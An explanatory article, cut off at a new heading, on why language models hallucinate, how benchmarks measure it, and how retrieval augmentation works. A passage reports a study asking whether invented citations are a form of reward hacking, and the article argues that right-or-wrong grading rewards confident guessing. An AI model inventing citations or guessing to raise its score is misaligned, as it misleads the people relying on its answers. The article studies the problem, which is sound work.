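# Reducing hallucination in language models with retrieval and self-reflection

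## What hallucination is and why language models do it

A large language model is a program that writes text in answer to a request, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their output is nearly always fluent, but some of it is false. Researchers call a model's fluent statement a *hallucination* if it is false or if the text the model should have relied on does not support it. Two remedies are widely used. Retrieval augmentation finds documents relevant to the request and gives them to the model before it answers. In self-reflection, the model assesses its own draft and revises it.

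*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives a small example. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

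### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are chunks of text that can be whole words or fragments. "DeepSeek", for instance, may split into D, EEP, SEE and K. The model's *context* is all the text it has available when it answers: the question, any instructions, any supplied documents, and the part of the answer already written. The model converts the context into numbers and uses many layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the context, and repeats the calculation for the next one. Because of the random draw, a model asked three times for the same person's birthday can give three different dates.

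The arithmetic depends on billions of fixed numbers, the model's weights, which training sets in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge corpus, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant, using example answers and rewards for good ones. The model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can recall from its weights after training, without documents. The fact that Stephen King published *The Shining* in 1977, for example, exists in the weights only as a tendency to give "1977" a high probability after certain words, not as an entry in a list that the model can look up.

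No step in this loop checks whether a statement is true. The model produces true dates and invented ones by the same calculation. The same calculation also produces *abstention*, which means declining to answer or admitting to not knowing. The model outputs "I don't know" when its weights and the context make those tokens likely.

### False statements and unsupported ones

A *factual error* is a statement that conflicts with the world, regardless of what was in the model's context. An *unfaithful statement* is one that the supplied documents do not support, even if it happens to be true. The two are easy to confuse because a made-up answer is often both. Suppose someone asks when *The Shining* came out and supplies one document.

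| The document | The model's answer | True? | Supported by the document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives 1977 | 1977 | yes | yes |
| summarises the plot, with no date | 1977 | yes | no |
| misprints the year as 1979 | 1979 | no | yes |
| summarises the plot, with no date | 1979 | no | no |

If a model answers 1977 from a plot summary that gives no date, the answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the summary, because the date came from the model's weights or a lucky guess. A model that copies a misprinted date from a document is being faithful to it, even though the answer is wrong. A checker that compares answers only with the document will therefore pass the misprint and flag the correct date.

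Reasoning errors are different because the model already has the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and got 1. Outdated knowledge causes another kind of error. A model may correctly learn who heads a government, then keep giving that name after an election held later than its training text. The answer is now factually wrong, even though it matches what the model was trained on, and a newer document would correct it.

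Papers do not use these terms consistently. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "faithfulness" to mean following the user's instructions, and counts a true statement as a hallucination if the model reached it only by chance. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, which would exclude a wrong answer prefaced with "I am not sure". Of the 24 first authors of hallucination papers they surveyed, 23 agreed that the field should separate confident error from expressed uncertainty, and 4 had done so in their own work.

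### Why rare facts go wrong

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two steps, one for each stage of training. For pretraining, they argue that a base model will state falsehoods even if its training text contains no errors.

Their argument compares writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half random errors, and the task of labelling each as valid or not. Any language model can serve as the sorter: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold (one divided by the number of possible errors). If true and false statements get similar probabilities, the sorting goes badly, and a model that draws its output from those probabilities will write some of the false ones. In symbols,

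error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. For birthdays the ratio is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration: the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share that they really have in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because wherever a gap remained, simply rescaling those probabilities would improve the model's training score.

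The remaining error, the sorting error, depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can reject a misspelling that was not in its training data. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so if a person's birthday is missing from the corpus, the right date is statistically indistinguishable from the 364 wrong ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) makes the same point about the date of *The Shining*. No rule dictates 1977, so a model can learn it only through repetition.

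An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing can be used to work out how often that happens. If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people who appear in it exactly once, then roughly 20% of further birthday statements would be about people who have not appeared at all. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The full theorem subtracts some corrections from this figure, so with perfect calibration the guaranteed minimum is only about 8% for a million training examples and about 18% for a hundred million.

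The result builds on a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. According to *Innovation* (2026), that theorem shows that a calibrated model must hallucinate, but it applies only when the probability of unseen facts exceeds an error term. Without an extra regularity assumption, this term grows with the corpus until the bound no longer implies any hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also do not claim that every language model must hallucinate. A program that used a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never do so. It would be badly calibrated as a model of human text, however, which supports their argument that the errors come from the goal of pretraining. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a broader result by Xu and colleagues (2024), a proof that no language model can match a true answer function on all inputs.

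### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain instead of inventing an answer. The second half of the argument is that it has not done so reliably because developers compare models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks reward guessing. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains, even if its guess is a birthday drawn at random with one chance in 365 of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for abstaining.

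They propose to change the scoring, and to state the rule in the question itself. Pick a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A guess then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the preprint gives 2 at this place, which does not fit its own formula). The table gives the average score for a guess at different levels of confidence.

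| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A few specialised benchmarks already penalise wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues think these will have little effect while the well-known leaderboards still reward guessing.

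The paper came out as a preprint in September 2025. A peer-reviewed version followed in *Nature* in April 2026, according to the web explainer *Why it makes things up*.

The scoring arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the paper does not test whether it explains how real models behave. Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In its own summary of the paper, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Some evidence does support the explanation. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), training with a moderate reward for "I don't know" on mathematics problems significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

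In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve versions of already released open models, some base and some post-trained. Invented citations rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the post-trained ones. Explicitly asking for sources greatly increased invented citations in the post-trained models but not in the base models. Before collecting any data, he had predicted that the rise would be concentrated where the incentive to invent was strongest, but it was not. Post-trained models are also better at following requests, including requests for citations, and that alone could produce the pattern. His answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven", and a proper test would have to change the reward during training.

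### Can a model tell which answers are guesses?

The most serious objection concerns p. A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model's confidence is higher for its true answers than for its false ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) doubt that the difference is large enough. They distinguish calibration from discrimination. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Under the 3-point penalty it would abstain on everything.

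Real models can partly distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The usual measure of this discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues find published values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 and above, which no method they know of reaches on such questions. A developer who wants a useful product may well accept more errors to keep those correct answers, regardless of what benchmarks reward.

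Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, take the objection much further. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has no internal representation of what it knows, so no reward scheme can teach it when to abstain, and only an external checker can. Their evidence comes largely from their own earlier experiments with such a checker, which may show that external checking works but do not show that nothing inside the model could help.

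Models do seem to have a useful internal signal of whether a question is answerable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models of 3 to 14 billion weights just before the first token of an answer. They compared the score of the most likely token to begin an answer with that of the most likely token to begin an abstention. The gap between the two separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, though it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. This is more signal than Ackermann and Emanuilov's position allows, but it is far from the 0.95 at which abstention has little downside. Spotting an unanswerable question is also not quite the same task as spotting one's own wrong answer. Better incentives can probably make a model abstain more often, but they cannot supply a fact it never learned, such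 as a person's birthday.

### Two ways to intervene

Kim and colleagues offer a practical test for whether a model is missing a fact. They take a question the model got wrong and rephrase it about ten times, without adding hints. If any version gets the right answer, the fact is in the weights and the model failed to apply it. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they treat the fact as absent or inaccessible. They re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucination, and those meant to reduce it worked far better on errors that rephrasing could correct.

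The remedies rest on two ideas. The first is to supply the missing fact. If a document in the model's context contains Kalai's birthday, the model can copy the date instead of guessing one of 365. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. The second idea is to have the model, or something outside it, check the draft for false statements. This requires some way to tell true statements from false ones, and a model checking alone has only the imperfect signal that Yona and colleagues describe.

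## How hallucination is measured

A *hallucination rate* is the number of hallucinations divided by the number of opportunities to produce one. The rate depends on whether whole answers or single statements are counted, whether they are checked against facts about the world or against a supplied document, and whether the denominator includes every question the model received or only some of them. Published error rates for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, range from about 10% to about 60%, varying with these choices and with how hard the questions are.

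### Answers and claims

A *claim* is one checkable statement taken from a longer answer. Suppose a model writes a paragraph about *The Shining* that contains ten claims. Nine are true, and the tenth gives the wrong year of publication, 1979. The hallucination rate is 100% if a grader counts answers, because the only answer contains a hallucination, but 10% if the grader counts claims, because one of the ten is false.

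The gap depends on length. If each claim has the same independent chance q of being false, an answer with n claims contains at least one false claim with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with fifty has a 64% chance. Measuring the share of answers that contain an error therefore makes a wordy model look worse than a terse one, even if their claims are equally reliable. Measuring the share of claims that are false can instead favor the wordy model, because a model can lower that rate by padding its answers with safe, obvious statements.

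In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) report a case from a set of Google tests in which a model described a photograph of a mural. The answer included all four facts that human annotators had marked as essential. But it also placed the artist's signature inside the mural in white letters, when the name is below the mural in black, so the whole answer failed.

Many researchers still grade whole answers, partly because it is easier. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared hallucination detectors on 17 datasets. They labelled only complete responses because they found it hard to define a smaller unit that would work equally well for summaries, mathematics and code.

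### The standard and the judge

Graders find factual errors by checking an answer against facts about the world, and unfaithful statements by checking it against a supplied document. The grader is now usually a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's answers. It receives the question, the answer and either a reference answer or the document, and it returns a label.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the labels with a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. A judge should mark "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replies that it can't be certain without checking a table, the label is "not attempted".

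### What to divide by

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of factual questions run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks language models. In April 2026 the company tested GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. These add up to more than 100% because accuracy is a share of all questions, while the hallucination rate is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 got about 57 right and 37 wrong. The other 6 were abstentions or partly correct answers, and the table counts them all as abstentions.

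| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 37 / 100 | 37% |
| questions the model answered | 37 / 94 | 39% |
| questions the model did not get right | 37 / 43 | 86% |

AA-Omniscience uses the last of these. With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstained,

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

This hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. It is easy to misread as the chance that any given answer is false. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro. That definition can't be right, because correct and incorrect answers would then add up to 142% of the total.

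A model with a low rate of this kind can still give poor answers. Jackson and colleagues report that Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of only 26%. That works out to about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones, so about 58% of its attempts were wrong, compared with about 39% for GPT-5.5. Haiku did abstain on most of the questions it didn't get right, which is useful if the developer can pass those questions to a search tool.

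### Short questions from memory

In the simplest tests, the model gets no documents and answers each question with one short fact. OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, has 4,326 such questions, and its judge labels each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, at least one AI model failed each question in a preliminary screening, so error rates on SimpleQA are higher than they would be for ordinary questions.

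Accuracy alone is not enough to measure hallucination. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes a comparison by OpenAI on SimpleQA, in which its model o4-mini seemed more accurate than a small version of GPT-5. But o4-mini guessed far more often and got 75% of the questions wrong, while the GPT-5 model abstained more and made fewer errors.

Some of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts the set to 1,000 questions, and it removes duplicates, balances the topics and reconciles conflicting sources. Scores on the cleaned set have risen quickly. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports 54.5% accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

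AA-Omniscience moves from trivia to professional knowledge. Its original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote them from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The instructions tell each model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The headline score is

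index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

so a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. In the scheme of Kalai and colleagues, this is a confidence threshold of 50%. At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 knew more: both had 39% accuracy to its 36%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%.

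The newest scores come from version 1.1, launched in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis, it has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. These figures imply that Carbon got about 59 of every 100 questions right and 5 wrong, while Fable got 68 right and 22 wrong. Fable's hallucination rate would therefore be about 69%, six times Carbon's, despite its higher accuracy.

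### Long answers, claim by claim

Short-answer tests are a poor guide to how accurate a model is when it writes a biography or a report, which may contain dozens of claims. FActScore, introduced by Sewon Min and colleagues in 2023, was an early and influential way to score such text. A language model splits a generated biography into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information each. A checker compares each fact with Wikipedia, and the score is the share that Wikipedia supports. The score measures only precision, so a model that writes three safe sentences about a person can outscore one that writes thirty informative ones. Biographies that the model declined to write don't count.

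SAFE, which researchers at Google DeepMind and collaborators published in 2024, extended the method beyond Wikipedia. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with a name. It discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes Google queries and checks whether the results support the claim. The same paper addressed FActScore's bias towards short answers with a measure that also rewards a response for the number of supported facts it contains, up to a limit that the evaluator sets.

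SAFE checks claims against search snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link. These are often too short to confirm or refute a claim. Suppose an answer correctly states that *The Shining* was Stephen King's third novel. A snippet that reads "*The Shining* is a 1977 horror novel by Stephen King" confirms the author and the year, but not that the novel was his third. Unless another query finds that detail, SAFE will mark the claim as unsupported, even though the full page may well confirm it. Such errors are most common for specific and obscure claims, where hallucination is also most likely.

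### Faithfulness to a document

Other tests give the model a document and check its output only against that document. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has run a public leaderboard since 2023 on which models must summarise documents using only the information in them. A classifier trained to check summaries against their sources judges each one, and the hallucination rate is the share it finds inconsistent. The rate therefore counts whole summaries, not individual errors.

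Google's FACTS Grounding uses longer and more varied material. People wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as finance, medicine and law. Each prompt includes an instruction to answer only from the document. In the current version, two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge each response, and a single unsupported claim fails it.

A model could pass such a test by saying almost nothing. If asked to explain from a company's report why revenue fell in the third quarter, it could reply that the company had faced challenges, which is faithful to the report but useless. The judges therefore also decide whether the response addresses the request, and they count it as inaccurate if it doesn't.

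### The FACTS suite

In December 2025, Google combined FACTS Grounding with three new tests. The overall score is the average accuracy across all four tests. Cheng and colleagues report results for 15 models.

| Part | What the model has to do | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | answer at length from a supplied document | 69.0% | 69.6% | 62.1% |
| Multimodal | answer a question about an image | 46.1% | 44.1% | 39.2% |
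| Parametric | answer a short question from memory | 76.4% | 55.8% | 30.6% |
| Search | answer a hard question with a web search tool | 83.8% | 77.7% | 73.2% |
| Overall | | 68.8% | 61.8% | 51.3% |

A response to an image question must cover the essential facts and contradict nothing. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had similar accuracy, but Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts more often (68.4% against 59.9%), while GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (64.7% against 57.3%).

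The Parametric and Search rows use different questions, which Google selected in different ways, so we cannot conclude that search raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 31% to 73%.

For Parametric, Google began with questions that interest many users, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. It kept questions that can be answered from Wikipedia but that five open models all got wrong from memory. For Search, it collected questions that require several steps, such as finding the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, each identified only by a clue. It then removed the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. The two tests also used different judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro for Parametric and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash for Search. A controlled comparison would give the same model the same questions with search on and off, as some experiments with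 SimpleQA have done.

Google's models also shaped the questions, and the effect on their scores is hard to predict. Parametric began with draft answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could favour Gemini models, though three human annotators checked every question. The filters for Search removed questions that earlier Gemini models could answer, which could lower Gemini models' scores.

### How often the judges are wrong

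Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges for FACTS Grounding on 320 responses that people had labelled. Readers can reconstruct the counts for the two judges they chose from the published precision and recall. According to the human labels, 252 of the responses were fully supported and 68 were not.

| Judge | Unsupported responses caught, of 68 | Supported responses wrongly failed, of 252 | Share of all responses passed |
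|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 77% |

GPT-5 caught more of the unsupported responses than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which missed half of them, but most of the responses GPT-5 flagged as unsupported were supported. A judge that passed every response would have agreed with the human labels 79% of the time, more often than GPT-5 (72%) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (76%), but it would have caught no hallucinations. The researchers therefore chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported responses.

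The two judges' average pass rate is about 70% on a sample where people passed 79% of responses. The published Grounding scores may be too low by a similar amount, although the error could differ for other models' responses. If the judges are equally strict with every model, the error doesn't change the ranking. Even then, the 0.6-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is too small to show which is better, because the confidence intervals are about two points on each side.

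Judge models also tend to favour their own outputs, which is why FACTS Grounding uses two judges from different companies. Parametric uses only Gemini 2.5 Pro, which grades each response three times. Cheng and colleagues compared this single judge with a panel that added OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, and the ranking of models stayed the same. This is reassuring, but matching a short answer to a reference is much easier than checking a long response against a long document.

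### Lower rates without more knowledge

A model can cut its hallucination rate by abstaining more. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about entities from a knowledge graph, provides a clear example. Two older open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave a response that matched the entity's description in 38.8% of cases, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%. The difference is entirely due to abstention, as Llama declined to answer about 31% of the questions and Gemma fewer than 3%.

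Llama is the safer of the two because abstaining reduced its wrong answers without reducing its right ones. But a model can also abstain too often. On the same benchmark, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions.

No single score handles abstention perfectly. A model that abstained from every question would have an AA-Omniscience index of 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch. Its hallucination rate would be 0%, the best possible. Artificial Analysis now includes accuracy and hallucination rate as separate parts of its general ranking of models, with accuracy counting twice as much, but a model that always abstained would still get the maximum score for hallucination rate. The main FACTS Parametric score is plain accuracy, so a model gains nothing by abstaining.

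Papers differ on whether a hedged wrong answer is a hallucination. AA-Omniscience counts an answer such as "I am not sure, but maybe 1979" as incorrect, because "not attempted" applies only when the model gives no answer. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. A drop in a published hallucination rate may therefore mean that a model knows more, abstains more or hedges more, depending on the paper.

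### Why leaderboards disagree

Claude 4.1 Opus led AA-Omniscience in November 2025, well ahead of GPT-5. A month later, GPT-5 had 56% accuracy on FACTS Parametric and Claude 4.1 Opus had 33%. AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers and FACTS does not, but this difference can't explain the reversal. The FACTS results include how often each model declined to answer, so one can rescore them by the AA-Omniscience formula. GPT-5 still leads, with about +25 against about −4 for Claude 4.1 Opus. The most likely cause is that FACTS asks popular trivia from Wikipedia, while AA-Omniscience asks for specialised professional facts. Different instructions and model settings may also contribute.

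Saturation makes scores hard to compare over time. Once most models can answer a question, it no longer distinguishes between them, so benchmark owners remove it. When Artificial Analysis did this for version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. The difference between GPT-5.5's 57% accuracy in April and Claude Fable 5.1's 68% in October is therefore not a reliable measure of progress. Developers may also train on published questions, but there is little sign of this in AA-Omniscience, where scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

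A model's measured failure rate can vary widely between tests. Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers to about 10% of the questions in FACTS Search and 55% in FACTS Parametric, and failed 38% of the tasks in FACTS Grounding. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that the model's hallucination rate on HalluHard, a test built from longer conversations, was about 60% without web search and 30% with it. To find out whether a remedy works, researchers have to keep the questions, the judge and the scoring rule the same and change only the remedy.

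## How retrieval augmentation works

Retrieval augmentation uses two programs. The *retriever* searches a collection of documents for text relevant to the request, and the *generator*, a language model, writes the answer with that text in its context. The common abbreviation, RAG, comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which combined a retriever for Wikipedia with BART, a small language model of the time. Current systems pass the documents to the generator differently, but many still find them in much the same way.

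### Finding the passages

The first step is to cut the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A cut can separate a fact from its subject, leaving a passage that contains "it came out in 1926" but not what "it" refers to. Putting the article's title at the start of every passage helps in such cases. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, whose retriever Lewis and colleagues used, did this in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020).

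Next, a neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in this retriever). A second encoder does the same for the question. The retriever then scores each passage by the dot product of the two vectors, which it computes by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. If the vectors had only two numbers each, a question vector of (2, 1) and a passage vector of (3, 1) would give a score of 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. A passage vector of (2.5, 1.6) would give 6.6, so that passage would rank lower. The passage vectors don't depend on the question, so the developer can compute them once and store them in an index.

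The encoders have to learn to place a question near the passages that answer it. Karpukhin and colleagues trained them on questions paired with a suitable passage, by minimising

−log [ exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(w)) ]

where s is the question's score with the right passage and the sum runs over its scores w with wrong ones. They processed 128 questions at a time, so the passages for the other 127 questions could serve as wrong ones. They also added one harder wrong passage per question, which shared many words with the question but did not contain the answer.

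The older alternative is keyword search. Its standard method, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*. A passage that calls Sauron the "villain" answers it, but a keyword search may miss that passage. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions with Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever and 59.1% with BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, by 68.8% to 63.2%, probably because people wrote those questions while looking at the passage and reused its words.

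Vectors have a mathematical limit too. Suppose that for every possible set of k passages out of n, some question should rank exactly those k above all others by a clear margin. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that the vectors then need at least

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

numbers each, where C(n, k) is the number of such sets and 2γ is the margin for vectors of length 1. With γ = 0.1 and a million passages, the minimum is only 12 for sets of two but 3,296 for sets of a thousand. Most web-scale search uses fewer than a thousand.

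The researchers also built a test from 50,000 short descriptions of people and their tastes, with questions such as who likes apples. Each question had two right descriptions, yet leading vector retrievers struggled to get even 20% of the right ones into their top 100. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because by the paper's extrapolation, vectors of 4,096 numbers, the longest tested, can represent every pair from 250 million documents. A more likely cause is how the encoders turn language into vectors. BM25 scored almost perfectly on the test, but on a smaller version its score fell by 89% when they replaced words with synonyms.

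Many systems therefore add a *reranker*, which reads the question and a passage together and can compare them word by word. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019) describes an early one, which rescored up to 1,000 passages found by BM25. Running a reranker on all 21 million passages would be far too slow, because each score depends on the question and so can't be computed in advance. Systems rerank only the results of a faster first search, so a reranker can't recover a passage that this search missed. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that matches claims on social media to scientific papers. It finds 50 candidates by vector search, reranks them and returns the best five.

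### Weighing the documents

Suppose a user asks for a novel by Ernest Hemingway and the year it came out. The retriever returns two passages, adapted here from an example in the paper by Lewis and colleagues. The first gives *A Farewell to Arms* and 1929, and the second gives *The Sun Also Rises* and 1926. Lewis and colleagues combine such documents by the formula

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

where x is the request, y is a possible answer and the sum runs over the documents z. The generator reads the request with one document at a time, and p(y|x,z) is the probability it then gives to the answer y. The weight of each document, p(z|x), is proportional to exp(dot product). If the two passages score 7 and 6.6, their weights are about 0.6 and 0.4. In practice the sum covers only the top-ranked documents, so the result is an approximation.

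Because the retriever's weights are part of the formula, one training process can improve both the retriever and the generator from pairs of questions and answers. Training increases a document's weight if it makes the right answer more likely, so nobody has to label the right document. However, Lewis and colleagues trained only the question encoder and the generator. They kept the passage vectors fixed because changing the passage encoder would have meant rebuilding the index repeatedly.

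An answer consists of many tokens, so there are two ways to apply the formula. *RAG-Sequence* weighs whole answers:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) Π p(yᵢ|x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

The product runs over the tokens yᵢ of the answer. The generator computes the probability of the complete answer once for each document, and the system then takes the weighted average. *RAG-Token* reverses the order of the sum and the product:

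p(y|x) ≈ Π Σ p(z|x) p(yᵢ|x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

It averages the predictions for the first token across all documents, picks a token, and averages again for the next one.

This difference can produce a false sentence from two true documents. For simplicity, we assume that the title and the year are one token each and that the generator always copies both from the passage it is reading.

| Answer | True? | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
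|---|---|---|---|
| *A Farewell to Arms*, 1929 | yes | 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| *The Sun Also Rises*, 1926 | yes | 0.40 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| *A Farewell to Arms*, 1926 | no | 0 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| *The Sun Also Rises*, 1929 | no | 0 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |

RAG-Token gives a total probability of 48% to answers that neither document supports. The document weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4 throughout, so even after the system has written *The Sun Also Rises*, the document about the other novel still has 60% of the weight in predicting the year.

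Always picking the most likely token would give a true answer here, but a small change to the example can make the answer false. Suppose the first passage makes the generator equally likely to begin with "A Farewell to Arms" or with "Hemingway's A Farewell to Arms". Each opening now has a probability of 0.3, so the system picks *The Sun Also Rises*, which has 0.4. The most likely year is still 1929, with 0.6, so the system writes that *The Sun Also Rises* came out in 1929. A real generator also bases the year on the title it has just written, which makes this error less likely.

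This mixing of passages can be useful. When Lewis and colleagues asked for a quiz clue about Hemingway, RAG-Token took one title from each of two passages and wrote a correct sentence that named both. RAG-Sequence is poorly suited to combining passages this way because it scores each answer against one document at a time.

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff et al., 2021) compared RAG-Token with RAG-Sequence in a chatbot that retrieved five documents. Human raters found hallucinations in 17.0% of RAG-Token responses and 9.6% of RAG-Sequence responses. This fits the example, but the raters judged only 100 responses per system, so the gap could be due to chance.

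### Reading all the passages at once

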